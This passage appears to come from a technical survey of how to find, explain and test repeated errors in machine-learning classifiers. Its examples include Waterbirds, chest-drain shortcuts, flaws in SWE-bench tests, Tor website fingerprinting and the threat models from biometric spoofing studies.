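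*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of errors using the classifier's own concepts. The classifier is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people understand, such as "black bill" or "forest background", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. For each misclassified image, the method switches each concept on and off and measures how much the predicted class changes. It keeps the ten most influential concepts per class and clusters the errors by their scores on these concepts. It then describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

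In a set of bird pictures, this explained why the classifier mistook some landbirds for waterbirds. It had wrongly predicted "medium size" for these landbirds, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The water behind the birds could not fully explain the mistakes, because the classifier correctly identified roughly 80% of landbirds shown on water.

This method requires concept labels, either from people or generated by a program. The classifier must also be a concept bottleneck model, and training one to study an existing classifier can change the errors. When Konforti and colleagues trained the two parts of a concept model one after the other, it correctly classified only 48% of waterbirds shown on land, compared with 75% for an ordinary network. An explanation of the concept model's errors may therefore not apply to the ordinary network.

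### Generating the missing cases

All these methods need data in which the failing group already appears. A carmaker may have no photographs of a small orange minivan in a snowy forest, although its classifier could have to recognise one. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues generate such images from text in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023). Their method, PromptAttack, takes a list of properties that an expert considers relevant and inserts them into a sentence template. An image generator produces several images for each sentence, and the program ranks the sentences by the classifier's median confidence on those images.

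For minivans, they varied viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 possible combinations. They tested 1,230 of these, selected so that every combination of values for any three of the five properties appeared at least once. At 16 images per combination, this took 19,680 images instead of almost 300,000.

One of the worst sentences described a small orange minivan from behind in front of a snowy forest. An older network called VGG16 labelled 25% of these pictures as snowplows, and another classifier made the same mistake in 300 out of 1,000 pictures. Snowplows are often orange, and their most distinctive part is at the front, where it can't be seen from behind. The second classifier still recognised the minivan when only one of the properties changed, so testing one property at a time would have missed this failing group.

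The generator may also draw something other than what the sentence describes, in which case a classifier's answer can be correct even though it doesn't match the sentence. Metzen and colleagues note that ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, mistook only 1% of the same pictures for snowplows, so most of them must show minivans. But when they collected 16 real photographs that fitted the description, ConvNeXt-B made the mistake on six and VGG16 on eight. Sixteen photographs are too few for a precise rate, but six out of 16 is clearly higher than 1%. The generated pictures helped find the problem but gave a poor estimate of how often it occurs.

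### Counting the correct cases

Errors that look alike may not form a slice. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A program that returns only the 10% it misses could mislead an analyst into thinking the classifier never recognises zebras with people.

Suppose a program returns 30 misclassified photographs of zebras with people, and the classifier misses 10% of all other zebras. What the 30 errors mean depends on how many photographs of zebras with people the dataset contains:

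| Zebras with people | Errors | Correct | Error rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 75% | People in the picture go with many more errors |
| 300 | 30 | 270 | 10% | People make no difference |
| 1,000 | 30 | 970 | 3% | People go with fewer errors |

The cluster of errors is identical in all three cases. It shows what share of the errors have the property, but the analyst needs to know what share of the cases with the property are errors. The two are related by

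P(error | property) / P(error) = P(property | error) / P(property)

A property indicates a higher error rate only if it is more common among the errors than in the data as a whole. Wu and colleagues found that experts analysing BiDAF had made the mistake of identifying a pattern in the wrong answers without checking the right ones for it.

The bird pictures, a collection called Waterbirds, provide a real case. Its makers pasted birds onto backgrounds so that most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. The group sizes and accuracies that Konforti and colleagues report for their concept model imply about 115 errors:

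| Group | Images | Errors | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 2,722 | 3 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Landbirds on water | 155 | 28 | 18% | 24% |
| Waterbirds on land | 44 | 23 | 52% | 20% |
| Waterbirds on water | 775 | 61 | 8% | 53% |

Waterbirds are misclassified less often on water than on land, since 95% of all waterbirds are on water but only 73% of the misclassified ones are. Someone who looked only at the errors might conclude that water backgrounds cause trouble for waterbirds, because waterbirds on water form a large, coherent group that makes up more than half of the errors. Waterbirds on land are the most serious slice, but they have the second-smallest number of errors.

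The comparison group also matters. The classifier's error rate for waterbirds on water is 8%, well above the 3% average for all images but below the 10% average for all waterbirds. The higher error rate relative to all images shows that the classifier is worse at waterbirds than landbirds, not that it has a problem with water.

CB-SLICE clusters only the errors, so its clusters need this check before they can be called slices. Methods that also use correct cases can have the same problem. Domino, for example, can put errors and correct cases that share a property in different groups.

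### Planted slices and Precision@10

To test whether a method finds real slices, researchers need a classifier whose slices they already know, so they usually plant some. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this in three ways:

- For a rare slice, they made one kind of example scarce in the training data, at 1% to 10%.
- For a correlation slice, they made the class go together with some other property, so that the classifier might learn the property instead. Chest drains do this naturally.
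- For a noisy label slice, they gave one kind of example wrong labels up to 30% of the time.

Domino, a method for finding failing groups, was tested in 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting contained planted groups on which predictions were less accurate. Some settings used trained classifiers, which can also fail on groups that nobody planted. Others used simulated predictions, with errors outside the planted groups spread at random. Domino found the planted groups in 36% of the settings, and earlier methods found them in no more than 23%.

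The usual score is Precision@10. Each group that a method returns has ten top images, those most likely to belong to it. For each planted slice, the evaluator takes the returned group with the most top images from that slice and records their share of the ten. The score is the average over the planted slices:

Precision@10 = (1/*m*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (top ten images of group *j* that belong to slice *i*) / 10

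where *m* is the number of planted slices. If the best groups for two planted slices contain nine and five matching images, the score is 0.7.

The score does not penalise a method for returning extra groups that match nothing, and more groups give it more chances of a lucky match. If a planted slice makes up 30% of the images and a method forms its groups at random, the best of four groups will score about 0.45 on average, and the best of ten about 0.53.

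Ten images can also misrepresent a large group. On Waterbirds, Domino scored 0.72 for the same concept model, but only 17% of all the images in its matched groups belonged to the planted slices. For CB-SLICE, the two figures were much closer, at 0.78 and 70%.

### The newest comparisons

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with four earlier methods and with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm that ignores errors. These are the Precision@10 scores when all of them analysed the same concept model:

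| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The comparison among Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight and K-means was reasonably fair, because the same rule set the number of groups for each. CB-SLICE had advantages over them. It returned ten groups on Waterbirds, while the others returned three to six, and it used concept labels that included the background, the property that defines the planted slices. HiBug2 also received these labels but still scored low.

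The third advantage is that CB-SLICE sorts only errors, which Konforti and colleagues give as a likely reason for its success. The two planted slices make up 5% of the Waterbirds images but 44% of the errors. Splitting the 115 errors into ten groups at random would give a Precision@10 of about 0.4, higher than GEORGE, HiBug2, Spotlight or K-means scored. CB-SLICE's 0.78 is still far better than chance, but the gap between 0.78 and 0.11 overstates how much its clustering contributes.

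Zhang and colleagues built a new benchmark to test GH-ESD. Three experts examined the errors of several detectors on about 12,000 images and defined 21 slices for detection. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices and to another 21 for segmentation, the task of outlining objects exactly. For detection, GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. HiBug2 scored the same when it used GH-ESD's language model, so the comparison with HiBug2 is the fairest in the study. GH-ESD's lead ranged from 0.01 for the top five images to 0.14 for the top 20. Two other methods scored about 0.3, but Zhang and colleagues had to adapt them because they were designed for whole images.

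GH-ESD also returned only 102 groups, compared with HiBug2's 3,666. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 74% of GH-ESD's groups as related to a known slice, but only 36% of HiBug2's. The same model had generated GH-ESD's conditions, so its classifications may have been biased towards their wording. The benchmark is easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer, which removed the unrelated errors that could mislead a method.

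Scores from different papers are not comparable, even when the dataset has the same name. On Waterbirds, Domino scored a perfect 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' test but only 0.53 in Konforti and colleagues' test of an ordinary network. One possible reason is that Konforti and colleagues drew a new test set in which the planted slices were as rare as in training, while the official test set has equal numbers of birds on both backgrounds.

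### Several blind spots at once

A real classifier may have many slices, but earlier benchmarks mostly planted one at a time. Plumb and colleagues, who call slices blind spots, planted up to three. They generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained classifiers to detect squares. They mislabelled every training picture with certain combinations of features, such as a square and a circle. The classifiers were then almost always wrong on pictures with these combinations and 99% accurate on the rest, so every blind spot was known.

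This made it possible to measure false discoveries as well. A returned group belonged to a blind spot if at least 80% of its images came from it, and a method found a blind spot if such groups together covered at least 80% of it. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to none. Plumb and colleagues repeated the test on photographs, where they lowered both limits to 50% and could not calculate false discoveries because the classifiers might have had other blind spots. The comparison included Barlow, which looks for blind spots with a decision tree:

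| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

All four methods analysed the same classifiers, and each could return at most ten groups on the shapes. PlaneSpot, however, is Plumb and colleagues' own method. Even the best method missed more than half of the blind spots in photographs, despite the lower limits.

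As the number of blind spots in the shape images rose from one to three, every method found a smaller share of them, and false discoveries became more common. The discovery rate generally fell in photographs too. Many of the methods' failures came from merging blind spots. If a method puts 60 images from one blind spot and 40 from another into a single group, neither blind spot makes up 80% of the group, so it counts as a false discovery even though every image in it belongs to a real blind spot. An analyst looking at the group might dismiss it as incoherent or notice only the larger part. Plumb and colleagues warn that merging can do harm, because earlier studies found that repairing one blind spot often makes the classifier worse on others.

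### What people conclude from a slice

Slice discovery usually ends with a person looking at a group of images and describing what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether these descriptions are right. They gave 15 computer science students groups of 20 images, chosen by Domino, by PlaneSpot or at random from a classifier's errors. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the classifier did worse, such as "broccoli on pizza".

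Johnson and colleagues then looked for other images that fitted each description, whether or not the classifier had got them right. They found enough for 136 descriptions and counted a description as correct if the classifier's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. Of the descriptions based on Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 49% of those based on PlaneSpot's and 35% of those based on random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Three students described each of the 20 groups from each method, so the descriptions were not independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

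PlaneSpot had found more of the planted blind spots in photographs than Domino, but here it came second. Although this could be chance, it is a reason not to choose a method by its benchmark score alone when people have to interpret the results.

How well a description fitted the group was almost unrelated to whether it was correct, with a correlation of 0.06. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods select the misclassified images from a coherent group and leave out the correctly classified ones, as in the zebra example. The students also often disagreed. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of these groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

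An analyst can run the same check on any suspected slice by collecting new cases that have the property, without first looking at the classifier's output. Suppose the classifier is wrong 10% of the time on average and the analyst collects 40 new cases. If the slice were no worse than average, eight or more errors would occur only about 4% of the time. They would occur 94% of the time if the slice's true error rate were 30%, but only 24% of the time if it were 15%. Detecting a smaller increase in the error rate therefore takes a much larger sample.

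## What causes a repeated error?

Once an analyst has confirmed on new data that a classifier keeps failing on the same unit or slice, the next step is to find out why, because different causes need different repairs. More training photographs won't help if the labels in the test set are wrong, for example. There are five common causes, each with its own test:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
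|---|---|---|
| Wrong label or faulty answer key | Relabel the cases without seeing the old label or the classifier's answer | The new labels agree with the classifier |
| Input that is ambiguous in itself | Compare the classifier with people, or with the best possible classifier | They make about as many errors |
| Too little training data | Add examples of the failing group and retrain | Errors fall by more than after adding the same number of other examples |
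| Reliance on a feature that merely accompanies the class | Change only that feature | The classifier's answer changes |
| Two units that overlap in the features used | Add or remove features | A feature on which the units differ ends the confusion |

Several causes can act at once. It makes sense to check the labels first, because the other tests assume that they are correct.

### Wrong labels and faulty answer keys

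Wrong labels are much more common among a classifier's apparent errors than in the data as a whole. Suppose 3% of the labels in a test set of 10,000 images with two classes are wrong, and a classifier recognises the true class 98% of the time. It makes 194 real errors on the 9,700 correctly labelled images. On the other 300, it gives the true class 294 times, and the test counts each of these answers as an error. So 60% of the apparent errors come from wrong labels. If the classifier were right only 80% of the time, the share would be 11%. Checking the labels therefore becomes more important as classifiers improve.

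Bad labels explained some, but not all, of the apparent errors that one large classifier made on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined all 676 of the classifier's apparent errors on a version of ImageNet in which a photograph can have several correct labels. A panel of five decided that 298 of them, or 44%, were not clear errors, because the classifier was right, the case was unclear or the original label was faulty. In the photograph that gave the paper its title, the label was "dough" and the classifier answered "bagel". The corrections raised the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. But 41% of the 378 remaining errors were ones that a person who knew the classes would find obviously wrong.

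The panel could see the classifier's answer and its confidence during this review, which may have made them more willing to accept the answer. In one case, they accepted "taxi" for a yellow car after identifying the city from a bridge in the background and finding pictures of its taxis online. They would be unlikely to have done this without knowing the classifier's answer. They also reviewed only apparent errors, so their corrections could raise the score but not lower it. A blind review would mix errors with correct cases and hide both the old labels and the classifier's answers.

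An answer key can also be a program, as in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems for language models whose solutions are graded by automatic tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

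The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If only a model that had seen the problems or their solutions during training could solve these 82, any other model could score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. However, some models have seen the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one, its reasoning included the name of a setting that the tests required but the description did not ask for. A faulty answer key can therefore make a model that has seen the answers look more capable than one that has not.

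OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 problems, and five engineers reviewed each one. They formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis, which is closer to a blind review. They judged 249 problems broken, while a separate review with AI agents found 200. For 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. An audit of failures alone would probably miss these problems, because incomplete solutions that pass are recorded as successes.

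### Ambiguous inputs and excess risk

Some inputs don't contain enough information for anyone to classify them reliably. Metzen and colleagues, who generated the pictures of orange minivans in the snow, allow for this in their definition of a systematic error. For a subgroup *z*, they define

excess risk(*z*) = risk(*z*) − baseline risk(*z*)

risk(*z*) = E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

baseline risk(*z*) = E[*L*(*p*(*x*), *y*)]

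Here *x* is an image from the subgroup, *y* is its class, and *L* is a loss that is higher for worse answers. *f*(*x*) stands for the class probabilities the classifier predicts, and *p*(*x*) for the true class probabilities given the image. The baseline risk is the part of the risk that no classifier can avoid. Metzen and colleagues rank subgroups by excess risk and call the top-ranked ones systematic errors if their excess risk is high enough.

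If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cars from vans and gets 20% wrong in each of two subgroups. Some images are toss-ups, in which both classes are equally likely, and even the best classifier gets half of those wrong. The others are clear:

| | Vehicles in fog | Vehicles seen from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 200 | 200 |
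| Classifier's errors | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Toss-ups | 72 | 8 |
| Unavoidable errors | 36 (18%) | 4 (2%) |
| Excess risk | 2 percentage points | 18 percentage points |

A better classifier could avoid up to 36 errors on vehicles seen from behind, but only four on vehicles in fog. The errors in fog may be just as harmful, but reducing them would take a better camera or a rule that the system makes no decision when visibility is poor.

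Nobody knows the true probabilities. Metzen and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing subgroups in which the classes should not overlap, so they can assume that the baseline risk is close to zero and rank subgroups by their ordinary risk. Researchers can also ask people to classify the same images. The best possible classifier makes no more errors than people do, so subtracting the human error rate gives a cautious estimate of the excess risk. If people misclassified 5% of the vehicles seen from behind, the estimate would be 15 percentage points instead of the true 18.

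The formula also treats the labels as true. One ImageNet photograph labelled "bee" shows a bee-fly, which is a type of fly. If every bee-fly had this label, the best possible classifier by this definition would answer "bee" for all of them. A classifier that correctly answered "fly" would have an error rate of 100% on bee-flies and a baseline risk of zero, so they would rank at the top of the list of systematic errors.

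### Hidden stratification and rare cases

In medical imaging, a single label often covers cases that look different. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets within a class. They suspected that a model does worse on subsets that are rare, poorly labelled or hard to see, or that lack a feature that usually accompanies the disease.

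Data from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues show why these causes are hard to separate. One model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures. They attribute the lower rate to the rarity of cervical fractures, but the model detected 95.7% of another type with only 29 cases. With so few cases, one more or one fewer missed fracture would change that rate by over three percentage points, so the comparison neither confirms nor rules out rarity as the cause.

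Rarity does not explain the errors in a second dataset, which contains limb X-rays labeled only as normal or abnormal. Metal implants made up 11% of the abnormal cases and worn joints 43%, but the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.98 for implants and only 0.76 for worn joints. Worn joints are harder to see. The original labels also marked only 60% of them as abnormal, so the model may have learned to ignore them. An analyst could separate these two explanations by correcting the labels and retraining the model.

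To test for rarity, an analyst can train two new versions of the model, one with 500 extra X-rays from the failing group and one with 500 extra X-rays chosen at random. If the first improves much more on the failing group, that group probably had too few examples. But the extra examples may also have weakened a misleading association in the training data. For instance, adding X-rays of collapsed lungs without chest drains makes the drain a less reliable sign of the disease. The analyst can distinguish these explanations only by testing how the drain itself affects the model's predictions.

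### Chest drains

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the problem with chest drains by having a radiologist review the mistakes of a well-known model trained on one of the largest public collections of chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients who were already being treated.

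The gap alone does not prove that the model relied on drains. Doctors may leave a small lung collapse without a drain, and small collapses are also harder to see. A direct test has to vary either the presence of a drain or the size of the collapse while keeping the other the same.

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, used an image generator to edit the collapse out of X-rays that showed both a collapsed lung and a drain. A generator trained on hospital data may remove the drain as well, because the two usually appear together, so they marked the drain as an area the generator could not change. This gave them 628 images with a drain but no collapsed lung, whereas the real test set had only 16.

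A classifier that was 93.3% accurate on the real test set was only 17.9% accurate on the edited images. It labelled the rest as showing a collapsed lung, presumably because they contained a drain. To check whether flaws in the editing were to blame, Pérez-García and colleagues trained a second classifier on another collection and also trained it to mark the exact location of the collapse and the drain. It was 93.7% accurate on the real images and 81.7% accurate on the edited ones. Flawed editing therefore can't explain most of the first classifier's failure, though the second may also rely on drains to some extent.

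Results on the real test set did not distinguish these two classifiers, and in another experiment such results would have led to choosing the wrong one. Pérez-García and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on positive cases from one collection and negative cases from another. It was 99.1% accurate on real images from the same two collections, but only 5.5% accurate after they edited out the signs of COVID-19. A classifier trained on positive and negative cases of the same origin was 74.4% accurate on the real images and 76.0% accurate on the edited ones.

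Later studies have also found the association with chest drains. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the 2019 result with new drain labels. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six newer models trained on X-rays together with text. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on collapsed lungs with drains than on those without, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, was no better than guessing at recognising collapsed lungs in another collection, so its score had little room to fall when drains were absent.

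In the latest study, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal features of MedCLIP, one of the six models. Its AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in 2019. The small gap does not show that the classifier ignores drains, because the study appears to have compared X-rays showing both a collapsed lung and a drain only with other X-rays that also had drains. A drain can't help a classifier separate two groups that both have one. The drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung were also unreliable, since a program had generated them. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of these patients' images and found drains in three that the program had labelled "no drain".

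*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses a better design for this purpose. Its test sets contain equal numbers of images for each combination of drain or no drain and collapsed or healthy lung. A classifier that detected only drains would get exactly half the images right, and all its errors would be on images showing a drain without a collapse or a collapse without a drain. However, each test set has only 100 images, or 25 per combination, so a 20% error rate in one combination would be uncertain by about 16 percentage points.

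Such designs also depend on someone thinking to check for drains. Both *Beyond Metadata* (2026) and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warn that failures can depend on properties missing from the hospital's records.

### Units that overlap

A classifier with good labels, clear inputs and plenty of data may also repeat an error because two units hardly differ on the features it uses. Overdorf, Juarez and colleagues (2017), in *How Unique is Your .onion?*, studied this with websites on Tor, a network that hides which sites its users visit. An eavesdropper cannot read the traffic but can train a classifier to guess the site from the size and timing of the data. The classifier's errors therefore protect the visitor.

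Overdorf and colleagues recorded 70 visits to each of 482 sites and tested three classifiers, which were right 70%, 78% and 81% of the time. Some sites were very hard to recognise, and the best classifier identified one of them in only one of 70 visits. A lack of data is unlikely to be the reason, since earlier studies had found that accuracy hardly improves beyond 40 visits per site, although that may not hold for a site that changes a lot between visits.

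The errors mostly involved sites of similar size, and most were mutual. In 73% to 81% of errors, a classifier that mistook site A for site B also mistook B for A on other visits. Overlapping features would produce this pattern. To confirm that they explain the confusion between a particular pair, an analyst can add a feature on which the two sites differ, such as the order in which their parts load, and see whether the confusion ends. Removing a feature tests whether it causes the confusion or prevents it. In Eberz's eye-tracking data, removing pupil diameter increased the number of pairs that always passed, so that feature had separated more pairs than it confused.

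Some pairs were simply the same site with two labels, so no feature could separate them. Overdorf and colleagues had removed 159 duplicates, sites available at more than one address, but had missed a few.

### Comparing several classifiers

Running several classifiers on the same cases can narrow down the cause before any of these tests. If only one classifier gets a case wrong, the information needed to classify it must be available, so the fault is probably in that classifier's features or training. If all of them get it wrong, the cause is more likely to be a problem with the data or the task, such as a wrong label or an ambiguous input.

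In the Tor study, all three classifiers were wrong in 31% of the cases that at least one of them got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have failed on about 1.3% of the visits (435 of 33,740). They actually all failed on at least eight times as many, including more than half of the visits that the best classifier got wrong. Combining the classifiers therefore raised accuracy very little, from 80.7% for the best single classifier to 80.9% for the best combination.

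All three classifiers gave the *same* wrong answer in only 2% of cases with an error. If wrong labels were the main cause, the classifiers would often have agreed on the true site. Their disagreement suggests that these visits did not look much like other visits to the same site. Visits with an unusual amount of data were three times as likely to cause an error in at least one classifier as to cause none. Comparing wrong answers does not work with only two classes, because there is only one possible wrong answer.

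Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to commercial systems in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They recorded the results in a failure matrix, with a row for each case, a column for each system and a 1 for each error. A row of ones is a systemic failure, a case that every system gets wrong. For example, if every voice assistant misunderstands a person, that person cannot solve the problem by switching to another one.

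Toups and colleagues analysed eleven datasets with three systems each and found more systemic failures than chance would produce in all of them. The expected rate for unrelated errors is the product of the three error rates:

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All wrong, if errors were unrelated | All wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (spoken commands) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
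| FER+ (facial expressions) | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| WAIMAI (positive or negative texts) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Improvements to a single system rarely fixed systemic failures, the cases that all three systems got wrong. When a system improved from one year to the next, these cases made up 27% of its earlier errors but only 10% of the errors it corrected. Amazon's system corrected 303 errors on WAIMAI in one year, and none were systemic failures.

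Systems can share many errors simply because some cases are harder than others, so a high rate of shared errors does not by itself identify a cause. Suppose each of three systems has a 60% chance of failing on the hardest fifth of cases and never fails on the rest. Even if their errors on each hard case are independent, all three will fail together on 4.3% of all cases. Each system's average error rate is 12%, so if every case were equally hard and errors were independent, all three would fail together on only 0.17% of cases.

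Toups and colleagues do not believe that the cases are harder for people, because they easily labelled a random sample of faces that all three systems got wrong. That makes ambiguity less likely, but the labels could still be wrong, because someone can find a face easy to read and still disagree with its label. WAIMAI may have faulty labels too, like the product reviews that d'Eon and colleagues' classifier got most confidently wrong.

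#### Why shared training data weakens the inference

Inferring from shared errors that the data or task is at fault assumes that the classifiers learned independently. If three classifiers are trained on the same X-rays, in which most collapsed lungs have a drain, all three may come to rely on drains and miss the same untreated patients. They would then fail on correctly labeled cases that a radiologist would find easy. The fault would be in the training data, and testing a fourth classifier trained on the same X-rays would only make the cases look harder than they are.

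Vasudevan and colleagues cite several studies of ImageNet that fit this explanation. Different classifiers made similar mistakes more often than chance would explain, but their mistakes overlapped with people's only slightly more than chance would explain. Training on larger and more varied data could make the classifiers' mistakes more diverse. Toups and colleagues expect systemic failures to become more common if companies build their products from the same components. Companies rarely publish their training data, so an outside analyst often can't tell whether the outputs of three commercial systems are independent.

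An analyst should therefore include at least one classifier with different training data, and ask people to classify the shared errors. In the chest drain experiment, an analyst who compared only classifiers trained on the first collection might have concluded that the edited images were impossible to classify, but the classifier trained on another collection got 82% of them right.

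## When is a repeated error an exploitable flaw?

An operator who knows the cause of a repeated error knows what to repair, but not how urgent the repair is. That depends partly on whether someone can gain from the error. Hardly anyone gains if a classifier always mistakes orange minivans in the snow for snowplows. But if a login system always mistakes a clerk for her manager, she may use his account, even though she causes only a tiny share of the errors.

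### Five conditions

A repeated error is exploitable if it meets five conditions, and an analyst can test each of them:

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The error recurs on new trials | Repeat the trials on another day and compare the error rate with what chance would produce |
| Someone can predict where it will occur | Give a tester only the information an attacker would have, and ask for a list of failing cases before any results are available |
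| That person can produce the input, or find the right accomplice or victim | Let the tester try it on the working system, with the time and money an attacker would have |
| There is something to gain | List what the error gives access to, and compare its value with the cost and risk of an attempt |
| The error survives retraining and other safeguards | Repeat the attempt after an update, with attempt limits, second checks and alarms switched on |

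The recurrence condition comes from research on error distributions, such as Eberz's. Prediction, means and gain correspond to an attacker's knowledge, capability and goal, the three parts of the threat model that Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) propose in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. The last condition follows from the arms race they describe, in which designers answer each new attack by retraining the classifier or adding features. The combined list and its tests are a synthesis of this work, not an established standard.

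The prediction test needs a comparison with random guessing. Suppose 2% of attacker-victim pairs always pass, and a tester who knows only everyone's age, sex and accent picks 20 pairs she expects to pass. Guessing would find 0.4 such pairs on average, and would find three or more only about 0.7% of the time. If the tester finds five, an attacker with the same information could probably find some too.

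Whether an attacker can produce the right input depends on the feature. Pupil size responds to light, so an attacker could influence it. But tiny involuntary eye movements probably make the timing of a person's gaze distinctive, and Eberz cites medical research in which people could not permanently suppress them. He therefore considers imitation unlikely to succeed, although none of his participants tried it.

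An attack is worth attempting if the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost, including the risk of getting caught. Suppose the clerk could gain €10,000 and puts the cost of an attempt at €2,000. She needs a chance of success above 20%. An average false accept rate (FAR) of 7% would deter her if she knew nothing else, but not if she knew that the system always accepts her as her manager. Besides gaining access, Biggio and colleagues list blocking legitimate users and extracting confidential information as goals, so a repeated false reject can also be exploitable if someone benefits from locking a colleague out.

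Retraining can remove an error, but it can also let an attacker influence the classifier through its training data. Biggio and colleagues tested a network intrusion detector that is regularly retrained to recognize normal traffic. One setting performed slightly better than another in an ordinary test, but worse once about 1% of the training data came from an attacker. The other setting's performance hardly changed until that share exceeded 30%.

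### Measuring security under attack

An ordinary test assumes that future inputs will resemble those in the test set. An attacker breaks this assumption by changing the inputs on purpose. Biggio and colleagues therefore propose writing down a threat model first, altering the data as an attacker who fits that model would, and measuring how far performance falls.

The description of the attacker has to state whether he wants to pass as one particular person or as anyone. It also has to state whether he knows the features, the learning algorithm and its settings, and whether he can see the classifier's decisions. Finally, it has to state whether he can influence the training data or only the inputs to the finished system, and how much of each input he can change. These details determine which simulated attack to run.

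One of their applications was a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint. Many people believed that an attacker would have to fake both. In the threat model, an impostor wants to pass as a particular user and knows which biometrics the system uses, but not how it combines them. He can fake the face or the fingerprint, but not both. Biggio and colleagues used comparison scores from 517 people and a threshold at which the system accepts 90% of genuine attempts:

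| Impostor | FAR |
|---|---|
| Uses his own face and finger | 0.1% |
| Has a perfect copy of the victim's face | 10% |
| Has a perfect copy of the victim's fingerprint | about 70% |

The system multiplies the evidence from the two biometrics, so an excellent fingerprint score can make up for a face that doesn't match. Biggio and colleagues simulated fakes by giving each impostor a genuine user's score for the copied feature, and they acknowledge that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. Even if real copies worked only a tenth as often, a fake fingerprint would still succeed at 70 times the rate measured in the ordinary test.

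An error analysis of the original data could not have revealed this, because none of the 266,772 impostor comparisons used a copy of the victim's finger.

### Random and chosen impostors

An attacker doesn't need a fake if he can choose who impersonates whom. A benchmark usually pairs attackers and victims without regard to resemblance, so its FAR is the chance that a random impostor passes as a random victim. If *pᵢⱼ* is the FAR of attacker *i* against victim *j*, choice changes that chance as follows:

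| What the attacker's side can choose | Chance of passing one check |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The average of *pᵢⱼ* over all pairs |
| The victim | The highest *pᵢⱼ* for attacker *i* |
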